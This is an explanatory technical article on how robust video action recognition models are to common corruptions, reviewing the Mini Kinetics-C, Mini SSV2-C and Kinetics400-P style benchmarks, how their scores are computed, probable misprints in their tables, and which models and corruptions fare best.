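# How robust video action recognition models are to common corruptions

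## What action recognition networks do and what can corrupt their input

Action recognition is the task of naming what happens in a short video, such as playing the violin, mowing a lawn or opening a box. An action recognition model is a neural network that takes a clip, usually 8 to 32 frames sampled from the video, and outputs one label from a fixed list of actions. Developers normally report its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test videos it labels correctly. These test videos come from the same collection as the training videos, but cameras in use produce lower-quality video. *TSM* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2018) lists self-driving and the processing of sensitive hospital video on local devices among the applications, and neither guarantees steady light or an unbroken connection. A corruption is a degradation of the input that nobody designed to mislead the model, such as noise, blur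 or packet loss. The less accuracy a model loses on corrupted input, the more robust it is.

### From camera to label

Video can be corrupted as the camera records it. In dim light, random errors appear in the pixel values (Gaussian noise), and because light arrives in discrete photons, the amount each pixel records fluctuates even when the scene is still (shot noise). An out-of-focus lens causes defocus blur, and a fast-moving camera causes motion blur. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) traces these effects to their causes for still images and adds weather, such as fog that hides objects and frost on the lens. For video, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds rain and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. *A Large-scale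 Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) also includes camera tilt, which rotates every frame by the same angle, and camera shake, which moves the picture around.

Raw video needs more bandwidth than most connections have, so an encoder compresses it by discarding fine detail and storing many frames as differences from their neighbours. Yi and colleagues distinguish two ways of running H.265, a widely used codec. The encoder either targets an average bit rate (ABR) or follows a constant rate factor (CRF), which governs how coarsely it rounds the numbers that describe the picture. Both methods leave artefacts such as blocky edges and smeared texture. An operator short of bandwidth may also send fewer frames per second.

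During transmission, bits can flip and packets of data can go missing. The decoder rebuilds many frames from earlier ones, so an error in one frame spreads to the frames that depend on it. One lost packet can therefore smear the hands and the lid for much longer than the moment of video it carried. If the stream stalls instead, the picture freezes while the person goes on opening the box.

Next, software picks the frames that form the clip. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes SlowFast, a network from Facebook's research group. One configuration takes a stretch of 64 consecutive frames and uses every 16th for one part of the network and every 2nd for another. At 30 frames per second, the 64 frames cover about 2.1 seconds. If the sender has halved the frame rate, they cover about 4.3 seconds and the lid appears to move twice as fast,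 even though every frame is flawless. A badly placed stretch can also miss the action and contain only a closed box.

Resizing comes after sampling. A common method scales the shorter side of the frame to 256 pixels and cuts out a central square of 224 by 224. That square covers about 43 per cent of a widescreen frame, so a box near the left edge may be lost. Feichtenhofer and colleagues avoid this at test time by taking three crops that span the frame. Enlarging small source videos produces pixelation.

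The network then computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Feichtenhofer and colleagues average the scores over 30 views of each video, ten clips with three crops each, which can reduce the effect of corruption that lasts only a second or so. Yi and colleagues score a single clip, so they have no averaging to reduce that effect. In both cases, the model assigns an action even to a black screen because it has no class for unreadable video.

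Researchers divide corruptions into spatial and temporal ones, based on how much of the video is needed to reproduce them. A spatial corruption, such as fog or shot noise, can be applied to each frame separately. A temporal corruption depends on several frames or alters their order, timing or transmission. Yi and colleagues classify compression, packet loss and frame-rate conversion as temporal, along with motion blur, which they generate from consecutive frames.

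### How the networks combine frames

The simplest way to recognize an action is to run an image network on every frame and average the results. The average is the same whatever order the frames are in, so such a model cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017, *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*). The designs described next all combine information from different frames at an earlier stage.

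A 2D network with a temporal module keeps the image network and adds an exchange between neighbouring frames that takes little computation. Each frame has a stack of feature maps, called channels. Lin and colleagues shift one eighth of the channels forward by one frame and another eighth back by one frame, and leave the rest in place. The 2D convolution that follows mixes all of a frame's channels, so it now combines features from three frames. Each further block extends the reach of the shift, and after seven blocks the first frame of an 8-frame clip can affect the features of the last. The shift adds no parameters or arithmetic. It sits in a side branch of each block so that the current frame's unshifted features remain available.

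A filter in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights that slides over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. In a 3D convolutional network, each filter also covers several frames, so it can respond to a moving edge. Carreira and Zisserman made their I3D network by "inflating" an image network. They copied each 2D filter N times along the time axis and divided the weights by N, so that a video made of one repeated photograph gets the same response as the photograph. At first, the inflated filter simply averages over frames. It becomes sensitive to motion during training, as the weights of the copies become different from one another. I3D trains on 64 frames at 25 frames per second, or 2.56 seconds of video.

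SlowFast processes the same stretch of video at two rates. It does this because a hand remains a hand throughout a wave, while its position changes quickly. In the configuration described above, the Slow pathway receives 4 frames and has many channels for appearance. The Fast pathway receives 32 frames but has only an eighth as many channels, and accounts for about 20 per cent of the computation. Lateral connections feed the Fast pathway's features into the Slow one at several depths. The network then averages each pathway's features over space and time, joins the two results and passes them to the classifier.

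A video transformer relates patches of a clip to one another instead of sliding filters over it. TimeSformer, introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021), cuts each frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a token) that also encodes its position and frame number. Each block of the network computes every token's similarity to other tokens and uses these similarities to take a weighted sum of their contents, an operation called attention. Comparing each patch of an 8-frame clip with all the others would require 1,569 comparisons per patch. TimeSformer instead compares a patch first with patches at the same location in other frames and then with patches in its own frame, which reduces this to 206. A token can use information from the far end of the clip in a single step, whereas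 a convolution has to pass it through many layers.

### Four datasets

Most of the robustness evidence comes from four collections of labelled videos. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) gives the counts for the first three, and Schiappa and colleagues give those for the fourth, Something-Something v2 (SSv2).

| Dataset | Classes | Videos | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
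| UCF101 | 101 | 13,320 | user uploads, about 7 seconds on average |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 6,766 | scenes from films and YouTube |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | YouTube, about 10 seconds each |
| SSv2 | 174 | 220,847 | people handling everyday objects, 3 to 5 seconds |

UCF101 is less varied than its size suggests. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (*UCF101*, 2012) assembled it from realistic uploads with cluttered backgrounds, but Kay and colleagues note that all the videos come from about 2,500 longer recordings. Seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair. The resolution is also low, at 240 by 320 pixels (*Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods*, 2016), so the usual resizing to 256 pixels slightly enlarges every frame.

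In this field, "clean" videos are those that have not been altered, though they may still have flaws. *Co-segmentation Inspired Attention Module for Video-based Computer Vision Tasks* (2021) lists camera motion, poor video quality and partial occlusion among the faults already present in HMDB51. Kinetics videos often have considerable camera shake, and their resolution and frame rate vary. The clean accuracy used as the baseline in robustness tests therefore already reflects some errors caused by bad footage.

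Kinetics-400 has also shrunk. In 2017 every class had at least 400 videos. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that by October 2020 the smallest class had 303 and the average was 683. The dataset had lost about a tenth of its videos, probably because Kay and colleagues released it as a list of YouTube addresses and uploaders delete videos. Two laboratories that report results on Kinetics-400 may therefore have tested on somewhat different sets of videos.

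The datasets differ most in what a label depends on. "Playing violin" and "playing trumpet" are both Kinetics classes, and one sharp frame showing the instrument is enough to tell them apart. Opening a box and closing it can consist of the same frames in opposite order, and many SSv2 actions become a different action when reversed. Bertasius and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer that applies attention only within each frame. It reached 76.9 per cent accuracy on Kinetics-400, against 78.0 for the version with divided attention, but on SSv2 the figures were 36.6 and 59.5. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with a different architecture. Their shift module gained 3.5 points on Kinetics and 31.3 on SSv2 over a network that averages frames. Kinetics classes vary, however, and Kay and colleagues say that a single image may not be enough to tell whether someone is dribbling a basketball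 or dunking it.

So a corruption that leaves each frame intact but disrupts the timing should reduce accuracy more on SSv2. Experiments with shuffled and reversed frames can test this.

### Corruptions, attacks and natural shifts

Three different things go under the name of robustness, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Common corruptions, such as a lost packet that smears several frames of the box video, arise independently of the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that the classifier f gives the correct label y for an input x after corruption c, averaged over corruptions according to how often they occur. In practice nobody knows those frequencies, so benchmark designers choose a list of corruptions and weight them equally. Yi and colleagues included less noise and blur than image benchmarks do, and more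 weather and system errors, to come closer to real conditions. A mean score on their benchmark therefore depends on their judgement about which corruptions affect real video.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone computes to make a particular model err. For example, an attacker might add a pattern to the box video that is too faint for a viewer to notice but makes the model output "closing". The relevant quantity here is the lowest value of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all additions δ below a fixed size. A model that does well on average can still fail in this worst case.

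In a natural distribution shift, unaltered footage differs from the training videos. Schiappa and colleagues collected YouTube videos of UCF101 actions in unusual circumstances, such as low light, underwater settings or performers in costume. For rain, they searched for videos filmed in it, while Yi and colleagues render it onto clean test videos. Rendering gives the experimenter the same video with and without rain, so any loss of accuracy is due to the rain. Videos filmed in rain show the real condition, but they have no dry version for comparison and may also differ in clothing, location and camera. How far results carry over from rendered to real conditions was unsettled even for still images. Yi and colleagues cite one study in which robustness to synthetic corruptions did not imply robustness to natural shifts, and another in which methods that helped on synthetic corruptions also helped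 on real blurry photographs.

### ImageNet-C, and why video needed its own tests

Corruption testing in its present form began with still images. Earlier studies had each tried a few corruptions. One made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise, and another found that training a network on one type of blur did not protect it against other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich standardised the practice in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) at five severity levels, producing 75 corrupted versions of the set. They discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to measure performance on corruptions absent from the network's training data.

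For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich summed a network's errors over the five levels and divided by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions would not dominate the average. AlexNet therefore scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also classifies clean images much better, with 23.9 per cent error against AlexNet's 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption added to each network's clean errors, the advantage over AlexNet almost disappeared. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on images in general.

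ImageNet-P, a companion dataset to ImageNet-C, is closer to video because it contains sequences of more than 30 frames. Each sequence is made by gradually tilting or brightening a single photograph, so it doesn't show an action being performed. The score measures how often an image classifier changes its answer over the sequence.

A test for action recognition has to include faults that a photograph cannot have, such as a lost packet that damages later frames, a changed frame rate, or a frozen picture. Corruptions that also occur in photographs behave differently in video. Noise drawn separately for each frame flickers, and a network built to detect change between frames responds to the flicker as well as the action. In a dataset such as SSv2, the correct label can also depend on the order of events, which no image benchmark measures. In 2021, Yi and colleagues published what they present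 as the first corruption benchmark for video classification, using subsets of Kinetics and SSv2. Schiappa and colleagues followed in 2023 with the full versions of both, plus UCF101 and HMDB51.

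## How corruption benchmarks for video are built and scored

To build a corruption benchmark, researchers take the test videos of an existing dataset, apply a fixed list of corruptions to each one at several strengths, and run trained models on the corrupted videos. The labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption. Yi and colleagues built Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C this way, and Schiappa and colleagues built HMDB51-P, UCF101-P, Kinetics400-P and SSv2-P. Each group reduces a model's results to a few scores, which depend on the corruptions chosen, their strengths, and the scoring formula. Two common formulas can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

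### The videos and the list of corruptions

Yi and colleagues randomly picked 200 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 87 of the 174 in SSv2 so they could run more experiments on half the data. They then applied 12 corruptions at five severity levels to the validation videos, which developers hold back from training, giving each video 60 corrupted versions. Kinetics has about 20,000 validation videos and SSv2 about 24,000, so if half the classes contain half the videos, the two benchmarks would hold roughly 600,000 and 720,000 corrupted videos. Picking one action out of 200 is easier than one out of 400, so accuracy on the 200-class subset, Mini Kinetics, is not comparable with published accuracy on the full dataset.

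Schiappa and colleagues kept all the classes and applied 18 corruptions at five levels, which gives 90 versions of each test video.

| Benchmark | Test videos | Versions of each | Corrupted videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51-P | 1,529 | 90 | 137,610 |
| UCF101-P | 3,782 | 90 | 340,380 |
| Kinetics400-P | 17,963 | 90 | 1,616,670 |
| SSv2-P | 24,777 | 90 | 2,229,930 |

The Kinetics400-P count is about 10% below the 20,000 validation videos that Yi and colleagues report, which fits the steady loss of Kinetics videos from YouTube. The totals overstate the benchmarks' effective size. For example, HMDB51-P has 137,610 files but only 1,529 different scenes, and a model that misclassifies one scene will probably misclassify many of its 90 versions.

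The two lists of corruptions have little in common.

| Kind | Yi and colleagues (12) | Schiappa and colleagues (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | shot | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Blur | motion | defocus, motion, zoom |
| Weather and light | fog, rain, brightness, contrast, saturation | none |
| Compression | H.265 ABR, H.265 CRF | JPEG, MPEG-1, MPEG-2 |
| Transmission | bit error, packet loss | none |
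| Camera position | none | rotation, variable rotation, translation |
| Timing and order | frame-rate conversion | sampling rate, reversal, jumbling, box jumbling, freezing |

Impulse noise replaces some pixels with random values, while speckle noise scales with the brightness of each pixel. Variable rotation turns every frame by a different random angle. Jumbling cuts the video into segments and shuffles the frames inside each one. Box jumbling shuffles the order of the segments but leaves each one intact. Freezing repeats the previous frame in place of the current one.

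Only shot noise and motion blur appear by name on both lists, and the two benchmarks produce motion blur differently. Yi and colleagues make it from consecutive frames, so a still background stays sharp while a moving hand smears. Schiappa and colleagues smear each frame with a kernel, a small grid of weights, whether or not anything in the scene is moving. Motion blur is therefore a temporal corruption in Mini Kinetics-C and a spatial one in Kinetics400-P, and the scores for it do not measure the same thing.

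Reversal and jumbling are unusual corruptions, because cameras and networks rarely play a video backwards, but they help show whether a model relies on the order of frames. They are a flawed measure of reliability, at least on SSv2, where a reversed video of someone opening a box shows someone closing it. If the label stays "opening", a model that correctly recognizes closing is marked wrong.

Both benchmarks apply corruptions one at a time, so neither tests their combined effect. Video filmed at night and sent over a poor connection, for example, has noise, blur and compression all at once.

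### What a severity level means

A severity level is a setting in the program that generates the corruption. For Gaussian noise, Schiappa and colleagues raise the standard deviation of the random values they add to the pixels. For defocus blur, they enlarge the disc that smears each point, and for rotation, they increase the angle. They describe most of these settings only in words. Their description of shot noise repeats the one for impulse noise, so it is unclear what changes from level to level. Yi and colleagues give no parameter values in their main text, but they have published their code.

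Jumbling shuffles frames within segments, which grow from 4 frames at level 1 to 64 at level 5 because a frame can move further from its proper place in a longer segment. Box jumbling shuffles the segments themselves, which shrink from 64 frames to 4 because many short pieces break up an action more than a few long ones. If the shuffling happens before the software samples its clip, a model that takes 64 consecutive frames receives parts of at most two segments at level 1 of box jumbling, each in its correct order, so its input is little disrupted.

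Level 3 of one corruption is not calibrated to be as hard as level 3 of another. For translation, Schiappa and colleagues cut a 224-pixel square from a random position in a 256-pixel picture, so the picture can shift from the centre by at most 16 pixels in either direction, half the difference between the two sizes. Models on Kinetics400-P keep between 89 and 99 per cent of their accuracy under translation, and between 36 and 87 per cent under Gaussian noise. These results do not show that action recognition copes better with a displaced camera than with noise, because a knocked camera can move the scene by far more than 16 pixels.

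The average over the five severity levels has no fixed meaning outside the benchmark because it weights every level equally, however often each occurs in real footage. Footage from a hospital corridor might have faint noise every night and severe noise almost never, so an operator would want the results for level 1 rather than the average.

### Three scores from the same accuracies

Yi and colleagues set out to estimate the same expectation over corruptions as Hendrycks and Dietterich, E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. They intend it for corruptions that the model did not meet in training, a condition that is hard to guarantee for models trained on web video. In place of the unknown real-world frequencies, they use plain averages. If A(c, s) is the accuracy under corruption c at severity s, then

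PC(c) = [A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5)] / 5

mPC = [PC(1) + … + PC(12)] / 12

rPC = mPC / A

A alone is clean accuracy, mPC is mean accuracy under corruption, and rPC is relative robustness. Yi and colleagues rank models by mPC. They also report rPC because clean accuracy varies with the number of frames, the sampling method and the architecture, and models with higher clean accuracy usually have higher mPC too.

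Schiappa and colleagues start from the loss instead. Writing A′ for accuracy on corrupted videos, they define absolute and relative robustness as

γa = 1 − (A − A′) / 100

γr = 1 − (A − A′) / A

Relative robustness, γr = 1 − (A − A′)/A, simplifies to A′/A, which is the same ratio as rPC. The two scores also match after averaging over corruptions and severity levels, because A is the same every time. Relative robustness can exceed 1 if a model does better on corrupted videos than on clean ones, as happened with one network trained on fog.

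The two papers therefore differ in the score they put beside the ratio. Mean corrupted accuracy measures what is left, and absolute robustness measures what was lost. The results for R3D, a 3D convolutional network, under Gaussian noise on HMDB51-P show how much this matters. Schiappa and colleagues tested one copy that they had trained from scratch on HMDB51 and another that had pretraining on Kinetics-400. Their table lists only the two robustness scores, but these are enough to recover the accuracies. Dividing 1 − γa by 1 − γr cancels the loss and leaves A/100, so

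A = 100 (1 − γa) / (1 − γr)

and A′ is γr times A. For the copy trained from scratch, A = 100 × 0.16 / 0.62, or about 26 per cent.

| R3D under Gaussian noise, HMDB51-P | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute robustness (published) | .84 | .63 |
| Relative robustness (published) | .38 | .36 |
| Clean accuracy (arithmetic) | 26% | 58% |
| Corrupted accuracy (arithmetic) | 10% | 21% |

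Pretraining made the network's absolute robustness score much worse and left its relative robustness score almost unchanged. Yet the pretrained copy classifies noisy videos correctly about twice as often as the copy without pretraining, so it is the better choice for a noisy camera.

Absolute robustness favours the weaker copy because it has less accuracy to lose. The copy trained from scratch has a clean accuracy of 26 per cent, so it can lose at most 26 points, and its absolute robustness cannot fall below .74. The pretrained copy's absolute robustness can fall as low as .42. Even a model that gives the same answer to every video scores the maximum of 1 on both absolute and relative robustness, though its accuracy is about 2 per cent if the 51 classes are equally common.

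Relative robustness can also understate the damage when clean accuracy is high. A model that falls from 98 to 94 per cent accuracy has a relative robustness of .96, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. The ratio is most useful for judging whether a model with better corrupted accuracy gained it by resisting corruption or just by being better at the task.

In their supplement, Schiappa and colleagues also use γr for a different score, which compares models trained on corrupted videos with models trained on clean ones. This score is 2 minus the ratio of the clean-trained model's accuracy to the corruption-trained model's accuracy. A score of .08 in the supplement's table therefore means that the clean-trained model was 1.92 times as accurate, not that a model kept 8 per cent of its accuracy.

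### Checking the published tables

The algebra that recovers clean accuracy can also reveal misprints. Clean accuracy is at most 100 per cent, so dividing a loss by it gives at least as large a number as dividing by 100. Relative robustness therefore cannot exceed absolute robustness when a corruption lowers accuracy. However, Schiappa and colleagues list .79 absolute and .82 relative for SlowFast under shot noise on Kinetics400-P.

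Two separate calculations suggest that SlowFast's relative score under shot noise should be .72 rather than .82. Its other noise results imply a clean accuracy of about 75 per cent, and a 21-point drop from 75 gives a relative score of .72. The published average of .53 for the four kinds of noise also requires a shot noise score of .72. This change would move SlowFast from the most robust of the four convolutional networks under shot noise to the least robust.

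Several other cells fail similar checks. All the corrected values below are arithmetic from the published figures.

| Benchmark and model | Corruption | Published (γa / γr) | Problem | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51-P, R3D from scratch | JPEG | .89 / .97 | relative exceeds absolute | γa = .99 |
| HMDB51-P, R3D pretrained | defocus blur | .95 / .45 | implies 9% clean accuracy, not 58% | γa = .68 |
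| HMDB51-P, X3D from scratch | digital average | .95 / .13 | the three rows average .87 | γr = .87 |
| UCF101-P, R3D pretrained | zoom blur | .63 / .68 | relative exceeds absolute | γa = .73 |
| SSv2-P, X3D | blur average | .90 / .67 | the three rows average .84 | γr = .84 |

Some of these errors also changed the reported averages. The category average for R3D trained from scratch is correct only if the JPEG value is .99, so the printed value is probably a typo. The defocus value of .95, however, was included in an average. The table gives the pretrained R3D an absolute robustness of .84 for blur as a whole, while the corrected rows average about .75. The .13 for X3D, a compact 3D convolutional network, is exactly 1 − .87, so it appears to be the loss rather than the score. On SSv2-P, correcting X3D's blur average moves the model from last place to first among the four tested.

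On both UCF101-P and HMDB51-P, the rows for sampling rate and reversal are identical to the second decimal for all eleven model versions. Copying is a likelier explanation than frame order making no difference to any of the models. For the pretrained MViT, a video transformer, both rows on HMDB51-P give an absolute score of .81 and a relative score of .53. Those scores imply a clean accuracy of about 40 per cent, while most of its other rows imply about 70. On SSv2-P the two rows differ widely, and I3D's relative score is .60 for sampling rate and .23 for reversal. The reversal results for the two smaller datasets are therefore weak evidence that models ignore order.

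In Yi and colleagues' paper, six of the eight mPC values for Mini SSV2-C are higher than the means of their twelve columns, though the values for Mini Kinetics-C match. For 3D ResNet-50, a 50-layer 3D convolutional network, the table lists 46.6, but the twelve columns average 44.1. A separate table in the paper gives 41.4 for spatial and 46.7 for temporal corruptions, which also average 44.1. The entry for TAM, a 2D network with a temporal module, is correct at 45.7, so recomputing the others moves TAM from fifth place to third and shrinks the gap in relative robustness between it and 3D ResNet-50 from 7.3 points to about 3.

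The paper also lists two mPC values on Mini SSV2-C for the smaller 3D ResNet-18 trained on clean videos. One table gives 42.6 and another gives 40.8, and the values in the columns support 40.8.

These checks are unreliable when a corruption lowers accuracy by only about a point, because the robustness scores are rounded to two decimals. For example, R3D under box jumbling on Kinetics400-P has .99 for both scores, which is compatible with any clean accuracy from 33 to 100 per cent. The checks also can't detect an accuracy that was already wrong before the scores were computed. They do show that a ranking which depends on one cell, or on the Mini SSV2-C averages, needs recalculating before it is used.

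### How the choice of corruptions sets the ranking

Even when calculated correctly, an average depends on which corruptions it includes. In Yi and colleagues' results on Mini Kinetics-C, 3D ResNet-50 has a higher mean corrupted accuracy than I3D (59.2% versus 57.7%), but it does not score higher on every corruption.

| Mini Kinetics-C | 3D ResNet-50 | I3D |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 49.6 | 56.1 |
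| Rain | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Fog | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| Contrast | 51.5 | 46.3 |
| Packet loss | 65.9 | 62.9 |
| Mean of all 12 | 59.2 | 57.7 |

3D ResNet-50 also scores higher on the other seven corruptions, so it leads on ten of the twelve. Equal weighting gives shot noise and rain a combined one sixth of the total. If they made up more than about 37 per cent of the corrupted footage, split equally, I3D would have the higher arithmetic mean. An outdoor camera in a wet, dark place could plausibly exceed that share, while an indoor camera on an unreliable network would fall far below it.

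A less extreme change in the weights also reverses the order of SlowFast and 3D ResNet-18, which score 54.3 and 53.3 on Mini Kinetics-C. SlowFast is ahead on eleven of the twelve corruptions, but under shot noise, the only noise corruption in the list, it scores 33.4 against 47.7. Noise makes up four of the eighteen corruptions that Schiappa and colleagues chose. If shot noise had that larger share of the weight on Mini Kinetics-C and the other corruptions split the rest equally, 3D ResNet-18 would lead by 52.4 to 51.2 (calculated from the scores). Both sets of weights are defensible, but neither is based on how often these faults occur in real video.

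Equally weighted corruptions also differ in how much they affect the ranking. Among the seven convolutional networks on Mini Kinetics-C, accuracy varies by 22.9 points under shot noise but by only 10.9 under frame-rate conversion, close to the 10.4-point range in clean accuracy. Frame-rate conversion therefore adds little information beyond clean accuracy, while shot noise can decide the order of networks with similar overall scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduced this imbalance on ImageNet-C by dividing each network's errors by AlexNet's, but neither video benchmark makes such a correction.

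Adding mild corruptions to a benchmark raises every model's average score. In Kinetics400-P, R3D keeps 97 per cent of its accuracy under the five temporal corruptions and 61 per cent under the four kinds of noise, so a benchmark with more temporal corruptions would make the same network look more robust. Separate scores for each corruption are therefore more useful than the mean, because an operator who knows which faults are common at a site can weight the scores to match.

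### Compressed sources, sampling and chance

Both groups add corruptions to videos that an encoder has already compressed, so the network receives crisp noise on top of a compressed picture. In a real camera, noise comes before compression, and the encoder discards some of the fine grain and turns some of it into blocky artefacts. Tests of compression are also affected, because a YouTube video has already lost much of its fine detail, and compressing it again may reduce a model's accuracy less than compressing footage fresh from the sensor would.

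Differences in resolution also make datasets harder to compare. If blur is applied before resizing, a disc of a given radius covers a larger part of the scene in UCF101's small frames than in a high-resolution Kinetics video, so the same severity level blurs UCF101 more.

The way software picks frames can also make a corruption easier or harder to handle. Yi and colleagues train and test every model on 32 frames, taken at a fixed stride across the video. For a ten-second video at 30 frames per second, the software takes roughly every ninth frame. If the rate drops to 15, it takes roughly every fifth, so the model still receives nearly the same moments. This probably helps explain why frame-rate conversion lowers accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.6 points on Mini Kinetics-C. If a model instead took 64 consecutive frames, the action would appear at double speed. The drop is larger on the shorter SSv2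 videos, at 3.4 to 11.9 points. A three-second video at 10 frames per second has only 30 frames, too few to fill the 32-frame clip without repeats.

Schiappa and colleagues took pretrained weights from PySlowFast, an open-source library whose models take different numbers of frames. This is closer to how developers use such models, but it mixes the effect of architecture with that of input length. One frozen or smeared frame is 1/8 of an 8-frame clip but only 1/32 of a 32-frame clip. The number of crops a model averages over also matters, because translation can push a hand out of a single central crop but may leave it inside one of three crops across the frame.

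Neither group publishes error bars, but part of the uncertainty can be calculated from the number of test videos. On HMDB51, with 1,529 test videos, a clean accuracy of 58 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about plus or minus 2.5 points. On Mini Kinetics, with roughly 10,000 videos, an accuracy of 59 per cent has a margin of about plus or minus 1 point. Averaging over 60 or 90 versions of the same videos narrows these margins less than averaging over new videos would, because the same scenes recur. Comparing two models on the same videos can narrow the margins further, but calculating by how much requires results for each video.

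The margins also leave out random variation between training runs. A network trained twice from different random starting weights will not reach exactly the same accuracy, and Yi and colleagues report one figure per model. They also start each test clip at a random frame within the first segment of the video. The 1.5-point gap between 3D ResNet-50 and I3D could be real or could disappear on a second run. TimeSformer's 12.2-point lead over 3D ResNet-50 on the same benchmark is far too large to come from the choice of test videos.

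## Results of the two large benchmark studies of 2021 and 2023

Yi and colleagues compared eight action recognition models in 2021, and Schiappa and colleagues compared six in 2023. The models all date from 2017 to 2021, so the results are a historical baseline for tests of later models. Both groups concluded that transformers withstand corruption better than convolutional networks. They disagreed about whether larger models are more robust, and their results for compression also conflict.

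### Models and training

The 2021 study tested seven convolutional networks and one transformer, TimeSformer. The convolutional networks include a 3D ResNet at two depths and S3D, a version of I3D that needs less computation because it replaces many of the 3D convolutions with 2D ones. Yi and colleagues trained every network on clean videos with the same initial learning rate, in batches of 32 clips (16 for TimeSformer, which needs more memory). Sharing these settings removes some differences between networks, but a learning rate that suits one design can lower the accuracy of another. Yi and colleagues also don't state in the main text which weights each network started from. This matters because TimeSformer's designers start it from an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

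| 2021 study (per cent) | Mini Kinetics-C: clean | Corrupted | Relative | Mini SSV2-C: clean | Corrupted | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 58.2 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| I3D | 70.5 | 57.7 | 81.8 | 58.5 | 46.1 | 78.9 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 40.8 | 76.9 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 54.3 | 78.5 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 74.3 |
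| X3D-M | 62.6 | 48.6 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 82.2 |

"Corrupted" stands for mean corrupted accuracy and "relative" for relative robustness. The Mini SSV2-C means were calculated from the twelve separate scores because most of the published means do not match those scores.

For Kinetics and SSv2, Schiappa and colleagues tested publicly available weights, so each network kept the training its designers had chosen. They found suitable SSv2 weights for only four of the six networks. For UCF101 and HMDB51, they trained the networks themselves. They trained R3D, I3D, SlowFast, X3D and MViT both from scratch and starting from Kinetics-400 weights, but TimeSformer has only a pretrained version. For testing, they took ten clips from each Kinetics video and five from each UCF101 or HMDB51 video.

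| 2023 study (relative robustness) | Noise | Blur | Compression | Camera motion | Mean of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinetics400-P** | | | | | |
| R3D | .61 | .70 | .88 | .85 | .80 |
| I3D | .61 | .72 | .87 | .85 | .80 |
| SlowFast | .53 | .73 | .89 | .81 | .78 |
| X3D | .62 | .75 | .86 | .84 | .80 |
| TimeSformer | .84 | .79 | .92 | .93 | .88 |
| MViT | .91 | .82 | .93 | .92 | .91 |
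| **SSv2-P** | | | | | |
| I3D | .40 | .76 | .51 | .65 | .56 |
| SlowFast | .22 | .76 | .48 | .59 | .51 |
| X3D | .67 | .84 | .78 | .67 | .71 |
| TimeSformer | .59 | .74 | .73 | .78 | .72 |

The table has no column for the fifth kind of corruption, which affects timing and frame order. It uses the corrected blur score for X3D on SSv2-P and recalculated means for SSv2-P. The published means are .05 to .08 higher, which is consistent with counting the uncorrupted videos as a sixth kind with a score of 1. TimeSformer and X3D have almost the same recalculated mean.

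### The corruptions that cost most accuracy

The averages below, calculated here from the published 2021 scores for all eight networks, show which corruptions reduced performance most on each dataset. They exclude frame-rate changes and transmission errors.

| Mean accuracy of eight networks | Mini Kinetics-C | Mini SSV2-C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| Fog | 44.0 | 39.8 |
| Contrast | 46.9 | 44.8 |
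| Shot noise | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| Rain | 51.2 | 30.8 |
| Motion blur | 55.2 | 34.8 |
| Saturation | 55.7 | 44.2 |
| H.265, constant rate factor | 59.7 | 50.2 |
| Brightness | 62.5 | 49.7 |
| H.265, average bit rate | 63.3 | 51.1 |

On Mini Kinetics-C, fog, contrast and shot noise reduced accuracy most. For Mini SSV2-C, Yi and colleagues name rain, shot noise and fog as the main weaknesses. Motion blur reduced accuracy on that dataset more than shot noise did, but they classify it as a temporal corruption and discuss it separately.

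Rain lowered accuracy by about 19 points on Mini Kinetics-C and 25 on Mini SSV2-C, even though the networks started with lower accuracy on the second dataset. Yi and colleagues suggest that rain damages information about time more than a change in contrast does. Moving streaks could do this by resembling or hiding an object's movement, but Yi and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. Rain also affected some networks much more than others. On Mini SSV2-C, it lowered TAM's accuracy from 61.8 to 19.2 per cent, but TimeSformer's only from 60.5 to 52.2.

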